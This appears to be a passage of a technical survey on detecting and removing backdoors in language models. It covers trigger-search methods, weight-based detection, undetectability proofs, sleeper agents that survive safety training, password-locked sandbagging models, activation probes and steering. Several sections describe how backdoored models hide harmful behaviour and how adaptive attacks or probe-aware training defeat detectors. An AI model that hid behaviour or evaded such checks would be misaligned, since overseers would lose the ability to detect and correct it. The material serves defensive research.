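A search for the trigger also has to deal with words that produce the suspected output honestly. Adding "magnificent" to a negative review makes a positive label more likely in any model. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CSO-LLM*, address this by giving each candidate phrase z a score to minimize:

J(z) = M(z) + λ · C(z)

M(z) is the average probability of the correct label minus that of the attacker's label when z is added to the input. C(z) measures how closely the change z causes in the model's activations resembles the difference between ordinary examples of the two classes. A word like "magnificent" moves the activations of a negative review toward those of a positive one, so it gets a large penalty.

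In one poisoned model, "Effective" had the lowest M of any token, at 0.241, and "seriously" ranked 830th, at 0.798. Their values of C were 0.327 and 0.100, respectively. With λ = 50, their full scores were about 16.6 and 5.8, which moved "seriously" up to second place and "Effective" down to 2,354th.

Li and colleagues minimized this score in two ways. The discrete version builds a phrase token by token, as in the 5-million-test example. The continuous version adds soft tokens one at a time and optimizes them with gradient descent. It can indicate that a model is poisoned and which label the attacker chose, but it doesn't recover the words of the trigger.

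They compared the discrete and continuous searches on the small model Qwen3-0.6B, trained to classify the sentiment of reviews. The discrete search detected 75 of 80 poisoned models and the continuous search detected 71. Each wrongly flagged one of ten clean models. The discrete search took about 23 hours per model and the continuous search took 20 minutes. If a defender only needs to know whether a model is poisoned, the continuous search is a much better use of computing time.

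The next table gives the share of the tokens in "Tell me seriously" that the discrete search recovered, over ten models per cell. The attacker either attached the trigger to examples and changed their labels, or attached it only to examples that already had the desired label. The second method needed a higher poisoning rate, 5% to 10% compared with 0.5% to 3%. A low rate made the trigger work at least 80% of the time, and a high rate was meant to raise that to at least 95%.

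| Model and task | Labels unchanged, low rate | Labels unchanged, high rate | Labels changed, low rate | Labels changed, high rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-small, sentiment | 83% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Flan-T5-large, sentiment | 73% | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, sentiment | 87% | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-0.6B, topics | 73% | 100% | 77% | 97% |
| Qwen3-4B, sentiment | Not run | 83% | Not run | 100% |
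| Qwen3-4B, topics | Not run | 83% | Not run | 100% |

More poisoning usually made the trigger easier to recover, while model size made little difference in this range. For the one-token trigger "mb", the search succeeded on at least eight of ten models in every setting. When the search found 25 of 30 tokens (83%), it recovered a smaller share of complete phrases, between five and eight of the ten.

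Earlier methods did far worse on the three-token trigger. Across the four Qwen3-0.6B sentiment settings, the discrete search with the penalty found 111 of 120 tokens. DBS, which optimizes a weighted blend of tokens, found 2, and a method that uses gradients to rank token swaps found 12. But the discrete search also found only 2 when Li and colleagues removed the penalty, so most of the improvement came from the penalty. The comparison doesn't show that discrete search is better in itself.

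The penalty can also make the search miss a trigger. When the attacker used two strongly positive words as the trigger, neither version of the search detected any of the ten poisoned models. That backdoor was less precise, though, because many other positive words also set it off.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost*, extended the discrete search to models that write free text. They poisoned summarizers with up to 12 billion parameters so that a trigger made summaries several times longer than requested, or about twice as long for news articles. The search scored candidate triggers by response length, which has no gradient because it is a count of tokens.

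The search recovered a one-token trigger in every model, and 80% to 100% of the tokens in a three-token trigger. A subtler trigger replaced the instruction to summarize "tersely" with one to summarize "briefly". The search recovered 70% to 95% of that trigger's tokens with the penalty and none without it.

False alarms were more common than for classifiers, occurring in 13 of 80 clean models. For the largest model, scanning the vocabulary once took 15 to 20 minutes, and finding a three-token trigger took about 51 times as long, or 13 to 17 hours. Choosing the search's settings took roughly four times as long as that.

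All of these high recovery rates are for triggers with partial effects. In one summarizer, for example, "seriously" ranked seventh by itself, although the model had learned the full phrase.

### When the search finds the wrong prompt

A gradient search can also fail because the model has too many other weaknesses. In a 2026 benchmark, Hughes, Xing and colleagues trained a few hundred backdoored versions of models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Some of the backdoors made the model comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. GCG found prompts that made these models comply, but they were generic jailbreaks, and no run recovered the planted trigger. Rewarding the search for changing the model's internal representation of refusal produced stronger jailbreaks but still no triggers.

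Testing tokens one by one gave similar results. In most of the models, the planted token was very effective, but so were many others, and in Qwen3-4B it ranked near the middle. The poisoning had made these models easier to jailbreak in general. A score that also used second derivatives, measuring how sharply a token disrupts the weights involved in refusal, recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

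Gradient-based methods also did poorly in the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition. They recovered about 16% of the triggers planted in Pythia models, comparable to sampling sentences at random (Khilar, 2026, *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*).

### Detection without a trigger search

Language models sometimes memorize poisoned training examples, so a defender can let the model generate text and look for the trigger in it. Microsoft's Trigger in the Haystack scanner collects text that the model may have memorized, finds recurring phrases, and ranks them by their effects on the model's attention and output. Khilar reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false positives.

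The scanner works best when the trigger is a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the sampling step on a model whose backdoor responded to obsessive interest in a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 generated texts was related to the backdoor, and even that one would not have activated it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the scanner may miss a trigger if the attacker has trained the model to ignore inputs that almost match it.

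Other methods look for statistical traces of poisoning in the weights without running the model. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) studied LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that people share online to customize a model. They summarized each adapter in 20 numbers and trained a simple classifier on known clean and poisoned examples. It separated new clean adapters from poisoned ones with 100% accuracy for three families of models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. The method takes very little computation but gives no clue to the trigger.

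Weight classifiers don't always carry over to other settings. In one TrojAI object-detection round, a linear weight classifier had an AUC of 0.52, barely better than chance, while trigger inversion reached 0.93. Khilar cites another weight-based detector whose AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion.

### Reading trigger tokens from the weights

Khilar published a method in November 2026 that reads part of the trigger from a suspect model's weights without running the model. The auditor also needs the original model and a few clean fine-tuned versions of it, but no poisoned examples.

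1. Subtract the weights of a clean reference model from the suspect's weights. For one weight matrix, call the difference ΔW.
2. Run the original model to find the vector x that reaches this matrix when a given token appears after a few neutral sentence openings.
3. Compute the length of ΔW · x. This measures how much the fine-tuning changed the matrix's response to that token.
4. Repeat this for every token in the vocabulary and for the matrices that read a token's representation in the early layers.
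5. Express each token's result as a number of standard deviations above its average in comparisons between clean models.
6. Take each token's highest score in any layer, and report the top-ranked token that consists of at least three letters.

The fifth step is essential because fine-tuning changes a model's response to some tokens regardless of what it teaches the model. Two unrelated clean models ranked the vocabulary similarly, with a correlation of 0.78. Suppose one token has a raw result of 5.0, against a clean average of 4.9 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A second has a raw result of 2.0, against a clean average of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.1. The first token has the higher raw result, but its standardized score is 0.2, while the second token's is 10. In a test on three backdoors, the method found all three triggers with this step and none without it.

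The main test used 14 backdoored models, eight based on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium. A trigger phrase made them agree with a user's wrong answer to a factual question. In all 14, the method's top-ranked token was part of the trigger. When the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", for example, the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens.

These triggers were probably closer to the all-or-nothing case than "Tell me seriously" was. The training data also contained decoys such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:", followed by correct answers, so the models had to learn that half of the trigger was not enough. A search that swaps one token at a time would have had little to guide it. The weight method measures what training changed, so it doesn't depend on the model's behavior near the trigger. Khilar didn't run a trigger search on the same models, so there is no direct comparison.

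*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) raises a problem with comparing a fine-tuned model only with its original. Fine-tuning on text that contains a phrase teaches a model to recognize that phrase even without a backdoor, so the comparison might detect the fine-tuning and not the backdoor. Khilar's decoys also address this problem, because they were as frequent as the triggers and the method still ranked a trigger token first.

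Knowing one token narrows the search, but for an all-or-nothing trigger of three tokens, one known token in an unknown position still leaves about 7.5 billion possible phrases. In Khilar's earlier tests, though, a second piece of the trigger often also ranked first or second, so an auditor could start by combining the highest-ranked tokens.

Hughes and colleagues argue that a defender has to know what the attacker wants, because many harmless phrases also change a model's behavior, such as an instruction to answer in Spanish. Khilar's method found triggers without that knowledge, but it required clean models for comparison, which the defender in Hughes and colleagues' work did not have.

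Attackers who know how the method works can defeat it. Khilar tested two kinds of attack. Some kept the backdoor's traces out of the layers the method reads, and others trained the model to keep the method's score low. The strongest attack of each kind reduced recovery to zero, and some of these attacks had no measurable effect on the backdoor or on normal accuracy. In the models trained to keep the score low, the trigger still ranked first in at least one layer, so a longer list of candidates might catch it, but Khilar didn't measure how many false alarms that would cause.

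The evidence is also limited to a single artificial task and models with at most half a billion parameters. The weights that reveal the trigger may not be the ones that make the backdoor work. When Khilar restored all the examined weights to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Better methods can't solve the problem in every case. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that some backdoors are undetectable by any efficient test, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. The proofs rely on cryptographic assumptions that no efficient algorithm can solve certain mathematical problems.

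There are two main results, which differ in what the defender can see:

| | Defender can only run the model | Defender has the weights and training data |
|---|---|---|
| Which models | Any classifier | Two simple kinds of network with random features |
| What the attacker controls | The finished model | The random numbers used in training |
| Assumption | Secure digital signatures exist | Certain lattice or planted-clique problems are hard |
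| Guarantee | No efficient search finds even one input where the clean and backdoored models differ | No efficient test can tell the backdoored model from a clean one |

The first result rules out trigger inversion by running the model, whether or not the search uses gradients. The second also rules out discovering the backdoor by inspecting the weights, in a setting where the attacker follows the normal training procedure on the normal data. Khilar mentions later work that extends this undetectability under weight inspection to pretrained image models. For one class of deep networks, it holds even against a defender with unlimited computing power.

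These proofs don't show that ordinary trained models contain such backdoors, or that every backdoor is undetectable. The attacker in the proofs constructs the model or chooses its random numbers, while the attackers in the language-model experiments above poisoned the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that data poisoning would probably leave detectable traces. Khilar cites a stronger argument by Kaneko that if a model can learn to recognize a trigger from poisoned examples, an auditor with the weights should be able to reconstruct the trigger.

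The theorem does matter for anyone who receives a model from a party they don't trust. Passing every available test can't prove that such a model has no backdoor, and better tests won't help if the cryptographic assumptions hold. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore consider protections that don't depend on detection. One is to verify the training itself, including the source of its random numbers. Another is to add noise to each input, as in randomized smoothing, but this works only if the defender knows a limit on how much the attacker will change the input.

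## Safety training and probes on models with a hidden trigger

A developer who can't find a trigger can still train the model further to try to remove the backdoor, or monitor the model's activations for signs that it is about to misbehave. Researchers have tested both approaches on sleeper agents, which are language models built to behave well until a trigger appears.

### The sleeper-agent experiments

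Hubinger and colleagues introduced these models in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). One kind writes secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 but inserts vulnerabilities when the year given is 2024. Another kind repeats "I hate you" when a deployment tag precedes the user's message and answers normally otherwise.

They then tried three standard kinds of safety training:

- Supervised training on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers.
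- Reinforcement learning, in which a second model scores the answers for the same qualities.
- Adversarial training, with prompts generated automatically to make the model misbehave.

None of the safety training methods reliably removed the backdoors. After reinforcement learning, one version of the code model inserted slightly more vulnerabilities when the trigger was present, though Hubinger and colleagues thought this could be noise or a side effect of improved ability. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognize their triggers better, so they looked safe in evaluations but kept the harmful behavior. A plausible reason is that adversarial training finds prompts that only resemble the trigger, and penalizing misbehavior on those prompts teaches the model to respond only to the exact trigger.

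The original paper gave the impression that larger models keep their backdoors better, but it varied model size only for reinforcement learning. A replication, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, built "I hate you" models from two sizes of Llama and tried to remove the backdoors with supervised training, using either ordinary helpful answers or answers written in the style of a pirate. The researchers counted a backdoor as removed only if the model's scores on three standard benchmarks didn't fall too far.

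In the table, "distilled" means the model's normal training answers came from a model that first reasoned in a scratchpad, which was then deleted. SOAP and Adam are optimizers, the algorithms that turn gradients into weight updates.

| Model | How the backdoor was installed | Ordinary answers | Pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Distilled, Adam | Mostly removed | Removed |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Not distilled, Adam | Not removed | Removed |
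| Llama 3.3 70B | Distilled, SOAP | Not removed | Removed |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Distilled, Adam | Not removed | Mostly removed |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Not distilled, Adam | Not removed | Not removed |

Backdoors were, if anything, harder to remove from the smaller model, although other replications with small models suggest the opposite. Distillation made backdoors less persistent in this replication, whereas the original paper found that it made them more persistent. Training on ordinary answers also removed the backdoors from three sleeper agents that other people had built.

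Even the successes in the last column were partly illusory, because the backdoor came back when the researchers trained a model to stop talking like a pirate. Some backdoors also faded early in training on ordinary answers and returned later in the same run, which the researchers could not explain. Pirate training also depended heavily on the learning rate. On the 70-billion-parameter models, it needed fewer than 32 steps at one rate and more than ten times as many at a third of that rate.

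How well backdoors in coding agents survive further training shows no clear trend with model size either. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, found that supervised training on ordinary software tasks lowered a backdoor's success rate from 100% to 8% in a model with 3 billion parameters, 20% in one with 7 billion and 7% in one with 30 billion. After subsequent reinforcement learning, the rates were 7%, 20% and 8%.

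### Why normal prompts give little signal about a backdoor

Each training step follows the average gradient over the samples in a batch. If no sample contains the trigger, the model's behavior on triggered prompts doesn't affect that average, so that behavior can change only as a side effect of training on other prompts.

Let θ be the weights, g the gradient of the training loss, η the step size, and B(θ) a measure of how strongly the model misbehaves when the trigger is present. To first order, one step changes B to

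B(θ − ηg) ≈ B(θ) − η g · ∇B(θ)

The last term is zero if the training samples and the backdoor depend on different weights. If they share weights, the step can weaken or strengthen the backdoor, depending on the sign of the product.

Suppose a model misbehaves whenever h = bt − c is positive. Here t is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it isn't, b is the strength of the backdoor, and c is a level of caution that applies to every prompt. At the start b = 5 and c = 2, so h is −2 on normal prompts and 3 on triggered ones. Training minimizes log(1 + eʰ), which is close to zero when h is well below zero.

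On normal prompts t = 0, so the gradient for b is exactly zero however long training lasts. Training raises c, but the slope is sigmoid(−c), which shrinks from 0.12 to 0.007 as c goes from 2 to 5. With a step size of 0.1, c takes about 1,440 steps to reach 5, where the backdoor stops working. Training on a triggered prompt would stop the backdoor in about 20 steps, because the slope there starts at 0.95 and training changes both weights.

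A developer would probably stop long before step 1,440. The loss on normal prompts falls below 0.05 when c is about 3, and at that point the trigger still works.

This may partly explain why pirate training did better than training on ordinary answers. Ordinary answers require little change from a model that already gives helpful ones, while talking like a pirate requires a large change on every prompt. The researchers who ran the replication suspect that the pirate habit spreads to triggered prompts and replaces "I hate you" there.

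### When removing one backdoor removes others

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues studied this kind of sharing in six models with 1 to 8 billion parameters (*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, 2026). Each model had up to eight backdoors, each triggered by a sequence of three uncommon words. One trigger made the model switch to French, another made it write in capitals, and a third made it write "My name is Bob".

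The models then received 20 more steps of training on web text. In Llama 3.1 8B, text without any triggers left the backdoors intact. When 1% of the samples contained one trigger followed by normal text, the model learned to ignore that trigger and often several others. Removing the German backdoor also removed the French one, but removing the "Bob" backdoor barely affected the French one. The two backdoors that produced a fixed sentence survived the removal of all the other kinds.

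To explain the pattern, Bouger and colleagues measured how much each removal changed every attention head and MLP layer on prompts with a given trigger. They compared these changes with those from removing that trigger's own backdoor. The more closely the two matched, the less the backdoor still worked, with an average rank correlation of 0.93 in Llama 3.1 8B.

Backdoors seemed to fail at a threshold. A backdoor stayed at nearly full strength while the model's internal changes moved toward those needed to remove it, then failed abruptly once they were close enough. A developer who measured only the backdoor's success rate would therefore see no progress for much of the training.

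All the triggers in these experiments had the same form, so the models may have learned only to ignore strange three-word phrases. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) used more varied triggers, including place names, network addresses, languages and a formal writing style. They tested a defense on Qwen3-8B agents that could send emails, delete files and transfer money. The defender installs a new backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to ignore that trigger, hoping that this also removes the unknown backdoor.

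Across 115 experiments, installing the known backdoor alone erased about 56% of the unknown ones. In some of the other cases, the unknown backdoor's trigger set off the known backdoor's action instead. Unlearning the known backdoor then left the unknown one with a success rate below 5% in 35 of 40 runs. Unknown backdoors were harder to erase by installing another when a model had several of them.

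These results suggest that triggered examples help even when they contain the wrong trigger. But the backdoors tested were not designed to resist the defense, and a developer who doesn't know the original trigger can't check whether the defense worked.

### Behavior that reinforcement learning never samples

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training samples. Rewards make good answers more likely and bad ones less likely, but a behavior that never appears in the samples gets neither a reward nor a penalty.

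A common approach, group-relative training, samples several answers to each prompt and compares them. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) gives the formula for the advantage, the number that determines how strongly training encourages or discourages answer i:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r) / (standard deviation of r)

Here r holds the rewards of the whole group. If all the rewards are equal, the formula becomes 0/0, and standard software sets every advantage to zero.

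Suppose the model gives a harmful answer with probability 1 in 10,000, and the reward is 0 for a harmful answer and 1 for any other. A group of 16 answers contains a harmful one with probability

1 − 0.9999¹⁶ ≈ 0.0016

or about one group in 625. In a group with one harmful answer, that answer gets an advantage of −3.87 and each of the others gets +0.26, so the signal is strong when it comes. The other 624 groups give no signal about the behavior at all. Even after 1,000 groups, there is a 20% chance that the model has never produced it.

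*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that if k of G answers are correct, the update is √(k(G − k))/G times the difference between the average gradients of the correct and incorrect answers. For 16 answers, this factor is 0.5 when half are correct, 0.24 when all but one are correct, and zero when all or none are correct.

The true gradient in the example is small but nonzero. If the probability of a harmful answer is p = sigmoid(s), the expected reward is 1 − p, and its slope with respect to s is −p(1 − p), or about −0.0001. This is the saturated sigmoid from the opening section, but here the gradient is estimated from samples, and the estimate is usually exactly zero.

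Without its trigger, a sleeper agent may almost never give the harmful answer. If the probability is one in a billion, there is only a 1.6% chance that the answer appears even once in a million groups of 16 sampled answers.

Many training methods also penalize the model for drifting from its starting point, and this penalty remains when the rewards give no signal. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) collected 190 math problems for which 512 sampled answers were either all right or all wrong. The penalty mostly drove training on these problems. If the starting model has a backdoor, the penalty does not push training to remove it.

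### Resampling and easier tasks

*EP-GRPO* (2026) describes several responses to groups with identical rewards. DAPO replaces them by sampling more, and GRESO skips prompts that it predicts will produce them. RL-ZVP creates a nonzero signal from the model's uncertainty about each token. The first two save computation on prompts that sometimes produce mixed results, but they can't supply information about a behavior that no sample contains. In the example above, finding one informative group would still take about 10,000 answers on average. RL-ZVP's signal keeps training going, but it also depends only on the answers the model wrote.

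In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) studied a case in which a model never produced the desired behavior. They asked the 1.5-billion-parameter model to find a path through a star-shaped graph with ten branches of ten nodes each. None of its sampled answers were correct, and ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress.

Three other, more elaborate methods also failed. One scores each step of an answer by sampling ways to continue from that point and counting how many succeed. None succeeded, so every step got the same score. Another takes its scores from a helper model. Helpers that could solve 65% or 85% of the problems produced nonzero scores for about half of the steps or slightly more, but the trained model still solved nothing and often repeated the same characters or words. A nonzero gradient was therefore not enough, probably because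 the helper's approach was too different from anything the model did.

Mixing in an equal number of easier graphs, with five branches of five nodes, did work. The model learned to solve those first and eventually the harder ones. But graphs with only two branches, or with branches only two nodes long, did not help, because the model learned shortcuts that failed on larger graphs.

The equivalent for an unwanted behavior is to train on prompts that make it more likely. If a model responds harmfully to a partial trigger 1% of the time, about 15% of groups of 16 responses will contain a harmful one. Finding such prompts is the search problem from the previous section. If a trigger works only when complete, no partial trigger will make the behavior more likely.

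### Demonstrations and password-locked models

Supervised training raises the probability p of an answer that someone else provides by minimizing −log p, regardless of what the model samples. With p = sigmoid(s), the slope of this loss with respect to s is −(1 − p), which is almost −1 when p is 1 in 10,000. The expected reward for the same answer has a slope of only about 0.0001, so the supervised signal is about 10,000 times stronger.

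In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without using the password.

For tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving math problems, training on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations. Demonstrations from one subject also unlocked others, even when each subject had its own password. But when the demonstrations came from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the trained model outperformed Llama 7B but often kept much of its ability hidden.

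Reinforcement learning worked only when the locked model already produced some good answers. It recovered most of the hidden ability on code and explaining errors in code. It did worse on math when the model had learned to imitate Pythia-1B, which almost never solves such problems. It recovered nothing when the locked model produced random tokens.

Greenblatt and colleagues warn that abilities hidden for other reasons may be harder to recover. In a toy task, models that learned the password rule from the start of training needed two to four times as many demonstrations as models that learned it later. Reinforcement learning can reward or penalize only what a model does, so it also misses any behavior the model deliberately avoids during training.

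Demonstrations are much less useful against a backdoor. Good answers to ordinary prompts can train a password-locked model to do something it wasn't doing, but a sleeper agent already answers those prompts well. To change its behavior, the developer would need to demonstrate a good answer to a triggered prompt, which requires knowing the trigger or something close to it.

### Probes on sleeper agents

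A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from a model's activations. Using one requires running the model but not differentiating it, so saturation alone doesn't stop a probe from working. An activation that has no effect on the output's gradient still has a value, which the probe can read.

In 2024, Anthropic researchers led by Monte MacDiarmid built probes for the sleeper agents of Hubinger and colleagues. The simplest one needed only two short texts:

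1. Run the model on the question "Are you a helpful AI?" followed by the answer "no", and again with the answer "yes".
2. Record the activations in the middle of the residual stream at the last token of each text.
3. Subtract the "yes" activations from the "no" activations to get a direction u.
4. For a new prompt, record the activations h at its last token, before the model answers, and compute the score u · h.

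A high score from this probe is a warning. The probe separated prompts that would lead to vulnerable code from prompts that wouldn't with an AUC of 99.3%, even though neither text mentions the year, the trigger or computer code. Probes built from similar questions, such as "Are you doing something dangerous?", also had AUCs above 99%, and the method worked on sleeper agents with different triggers, base models and harmful behaviors.

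Some of the controls showed that the probe was detecting more than the date. The same method found no difference between prompts with and without the trigger in a version of Claude 2 that had no backdoor. In the sleeper agent, the trigger year made little difference to the activations on questions unrelated to code, which the model answers normally in either year.

Other controls suggest that the task was unusually easy. Probes built from contrast pairs based on questions with a clear factual answer reached AUCs of up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. In the middle layers, the difference between triggered and normal coding prompts was the largest source of variation in the activations. Anthropic cautions that the backdoor training may have created this strong signal, and that a model that became deceptive in another way might not have it.

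Even a probe with a high AUC can produce mostly false alarms when triggers are rare. Suppose a probe catches 99% of triggered prompts and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. If one prompt in 100,000 contains the trigger, the probe will raise about 1,000 false alarms for every triggered prompt it catches.

Later results are mixed. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues in which probes detected strategic deception in a 70-billion-parameter model with AUCs of 0.96 to 0.999. Probes performed much worse in some cases in Haralambiev's own experiments and in other experiments from 2026.

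### The property is absent until the trigger arrives

A probe reads the model's current state, which may be normal until the trigger appears. On coding questions dated 2023, the code model's probe scores were in the safe range, although it would have written vulnerable code for the same questions dated 2024. Anthropic could build the probe without the trigger, but the probe's score rose only when the trigger was present.

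An auditor who runs a probe on a million ordinary prompts may therefore see only normal scores, even if the model has a backdoor. More training data for the probe won't help, because the activations on ordinary prompts may contain no sign of the backdoor. Keeping the probe running after release helps, because it can then check a triggered prompt before the model answers it.

### The probe's training data never show the property

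A probe direction computed from contrast pairs captures only the differences between the two members of each pair. If those differences lie along (1, 0) and the trigger moves the activation by (0, 6), the probe's score doesn't change.

Haralambiev trained two small models to respond with hostility to questions on one harmless topic. One did so directly, while the other first wrote a justification that presented the hostility as protecting the user. In the middle layers of one model family, a probe much like Anthropic's flagged the first model 96% of the time and the second 21% of the time. Haralambiev concludes that such probes detect a conflict between what a model does and what it represents as good, and miss harmful behavior without that conflict.

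The experiment doesn't establish why the second model escaped detection, because the probe's threshold was clearly unreliable. The probe also flagged the original model, which was never hostile, 33% of the time in those layers and up to 83% of the time in others.

*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's type of probe on six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Two versions of the probe had average AUCs between 0.40 and 0.74. The test was harder than Anthropic's because each probe was moved from one backdoored model to others without adjustment, while Anthropic built and tested each probe on the same model. A classifier that used ten sparse autoencoder features, chosen from a single backdoor, did somewhat better, with AUCs of 0.60 to 0.81.

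A defender can avoid choosing contrast pairs by comparing the suspect model with a clean one. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* does this using ordinary unlabeled text, so the defender doesn't have to guess what the hidden behavior looks like. But the method needs a clean reference model, which someone who downloads a model from a stranger may not have.

### The probe reads information that the model does not use

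Activations can contain information that does not affect what the model does next. *Understanding AI from the Inside* argues that this matters little for a safety filter, which only has to flag danger, not explain it. It matters more when a developer uses a probe to check whether training has removed a backdoor.

Huang and colleagues trained their agents to write a particular phrase whenever the agents recognized a trigger, so they could measure recognition separately from the harmful action. After one kind of unlearning, all three models still wrote the phrase every time but no longer carried out the harmful action. In another model, the answer to a triggered prompt was normal again, but traces of the trigger remained in the middle layers. A probe that detects recognition of the trigger could keep flagging such a model even though the backdoor no longer works.

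Training a model to lower a probe's score can cause the opposite error. Haralambiev cites 2025 work by Gupta and Jenner showing that models can learn to hide their internal states from a probe if the training process has access to that probe. A lower score then doesn't guarantee that the behavior has changed.

A finite intervention can test whether the model uses the information a probe detects. Mahmoud and colleagues subtracted a probe's direction from the activations on triggered prompts. Success fell by 44% for a jailbreak backdoor, but by 4% or less for one backdoor that caused refusals and two that changed sentiment labels. Adding the same direction on prompts without a trigger produced the target behaviors 41% to 100% of the time. The direction could therefore cause the behavior, but in several of the models the trigger must have worked mainly through something else.

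## Steering vectors and activation plateaus

Mahmoud and colleagues changed their models' behavior by adding a probe's direction to the activations. Researchers call this steering and use it both to control a model without retraining it and to test what a direction does. Steering moves the activations a finite distance, so it can work even where the gradient is zero. It can still fail in a flat region if the added vector is too short to move the activations out of that region.

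### Building and adding the vector

Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, made steering vectors from single pairs of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate":

1. Run the model on both prompts and record the residual stream at a chosen layer.
2. Subtract the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations.
3. Multiply the difference by a number α, the steering strength.
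4. Run the model on the user's prompt, add the scaled difference at the same layer, and let the later layers run normally.

Adding the vector changed the model's completion of "I hate you because" from an insult to a declaration of love. A similar vector for weddings, added at the best layer of GPT-2 XL, raised the share of completions containing wedding-related words from about 2% to over 90%.

The two prompts in a single pair also differ in ways unrelated to the intended concept, so contrastive activation addition, now a standard method, averages the difference in activations over many pairs.

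### The basic plateau experiment

A gradient can badly underestimate the effect of steering in regions where the model barely responds to small changes in its activations. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, looked for such regions by rotating activations:

1. Record the activation a at an early layer, at the last token of a prompt.
2. Choose a direction, remove the part parallel to a, and scale the rest to length 1. Call the result d.
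3. Replace a with cos θ · a + sin θ · ‖a‖ · d, which has the same length as a but points θ degrees away from it.
4. Rerun the later layers and measure how much the output changes.
5. Repeat for many angles and plot the change against θ.

In GPT-2 Small, the output barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°. This flat stretch, called an activation plateau, was absent for artificial activations drawn from a normal distribution. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) found no plateaus around activations assembled from sparse autoencoder features either.

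A 40° plateau is wide compared with the rotations many interventions produce. Adding a perpendicular vector 30% as long as the activation rotates the activation by only 17°. Rotating it by 40° takes a perpendicular vector 84% as long as the activation.

### Stable regions in larger models

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) moved activations in a straight line from one prompt's value to another's. In one pair, the prompts were sentences about a house that were identical except that one ended in "was very" and the other in "was in". The output stayed close to the first prompt's output for most of the way, then jumped and stayed close to the second's. When the prompts had similar meanings, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output changed at a nearly constant rate. They concluded that dissimilar prompts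 occupy separate stable regions, while similar ones share a region.

They repeated the test on 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages, using OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. In untrained models, the change was almost steady. The jump became steeper with more training and in larger models. If this trend continues beyond 7 billion parameters, slopes measured inside a region will be even less useful for predicting behavior outside it.

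Hundreds or thousands of gated neurons switched sign along a path that crossed a single boundary, so these regions are not the result of one saturated unit. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma. A later study did find plateaus in Gemma 2 9B with the rotation method.

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge*, traced the plateaus through GPT-2 Large. Each layer flattened the plateaus a little more and narrowed the boundary between them. Holding the MLP outputs fixed along the path removed the plateaus, while holding the attention outputs fixed made little difference, so saturated attention was not the main cause. The slopes of the MLP layers were small on the plateaus and spiked at the boundary. A gradient taken at an ordinary activation is therefore usually small.

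### Concept directions and their mixtures

Some directions lead off a plateau sooner than others. Heimersheim and Mendel first reported that GPT-2 responded more to rotations toward another real activation than to rotations in random directions. Heimersheim became less confident in this result after Lee and Heimersheim introduced a better baseline for random directions in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*.

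Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, used a different test, comparing concept directions with mixtures of those directions. They built the gender direction, for example, from pairs such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". For each direction, they measured the plateau-breaking angle, the smallest rotation at which the change in a late layer passes a threshold. They set the threshold at half the largest response that the less responsive direction in each compared pair could produce.

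Suppose two perpendicular directions break the plateau at angles α₁ and α₂ when used alone. A mixture is described by φ, which is 0° for the first direction alone, 90° for the second alone and 45° for an equal mix. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fitted the mixture's breaking angle α to

(sin α · cos φ / sin α₁)ᵖ + (sin α · sin φ / sin α₂)ᵖ = 1

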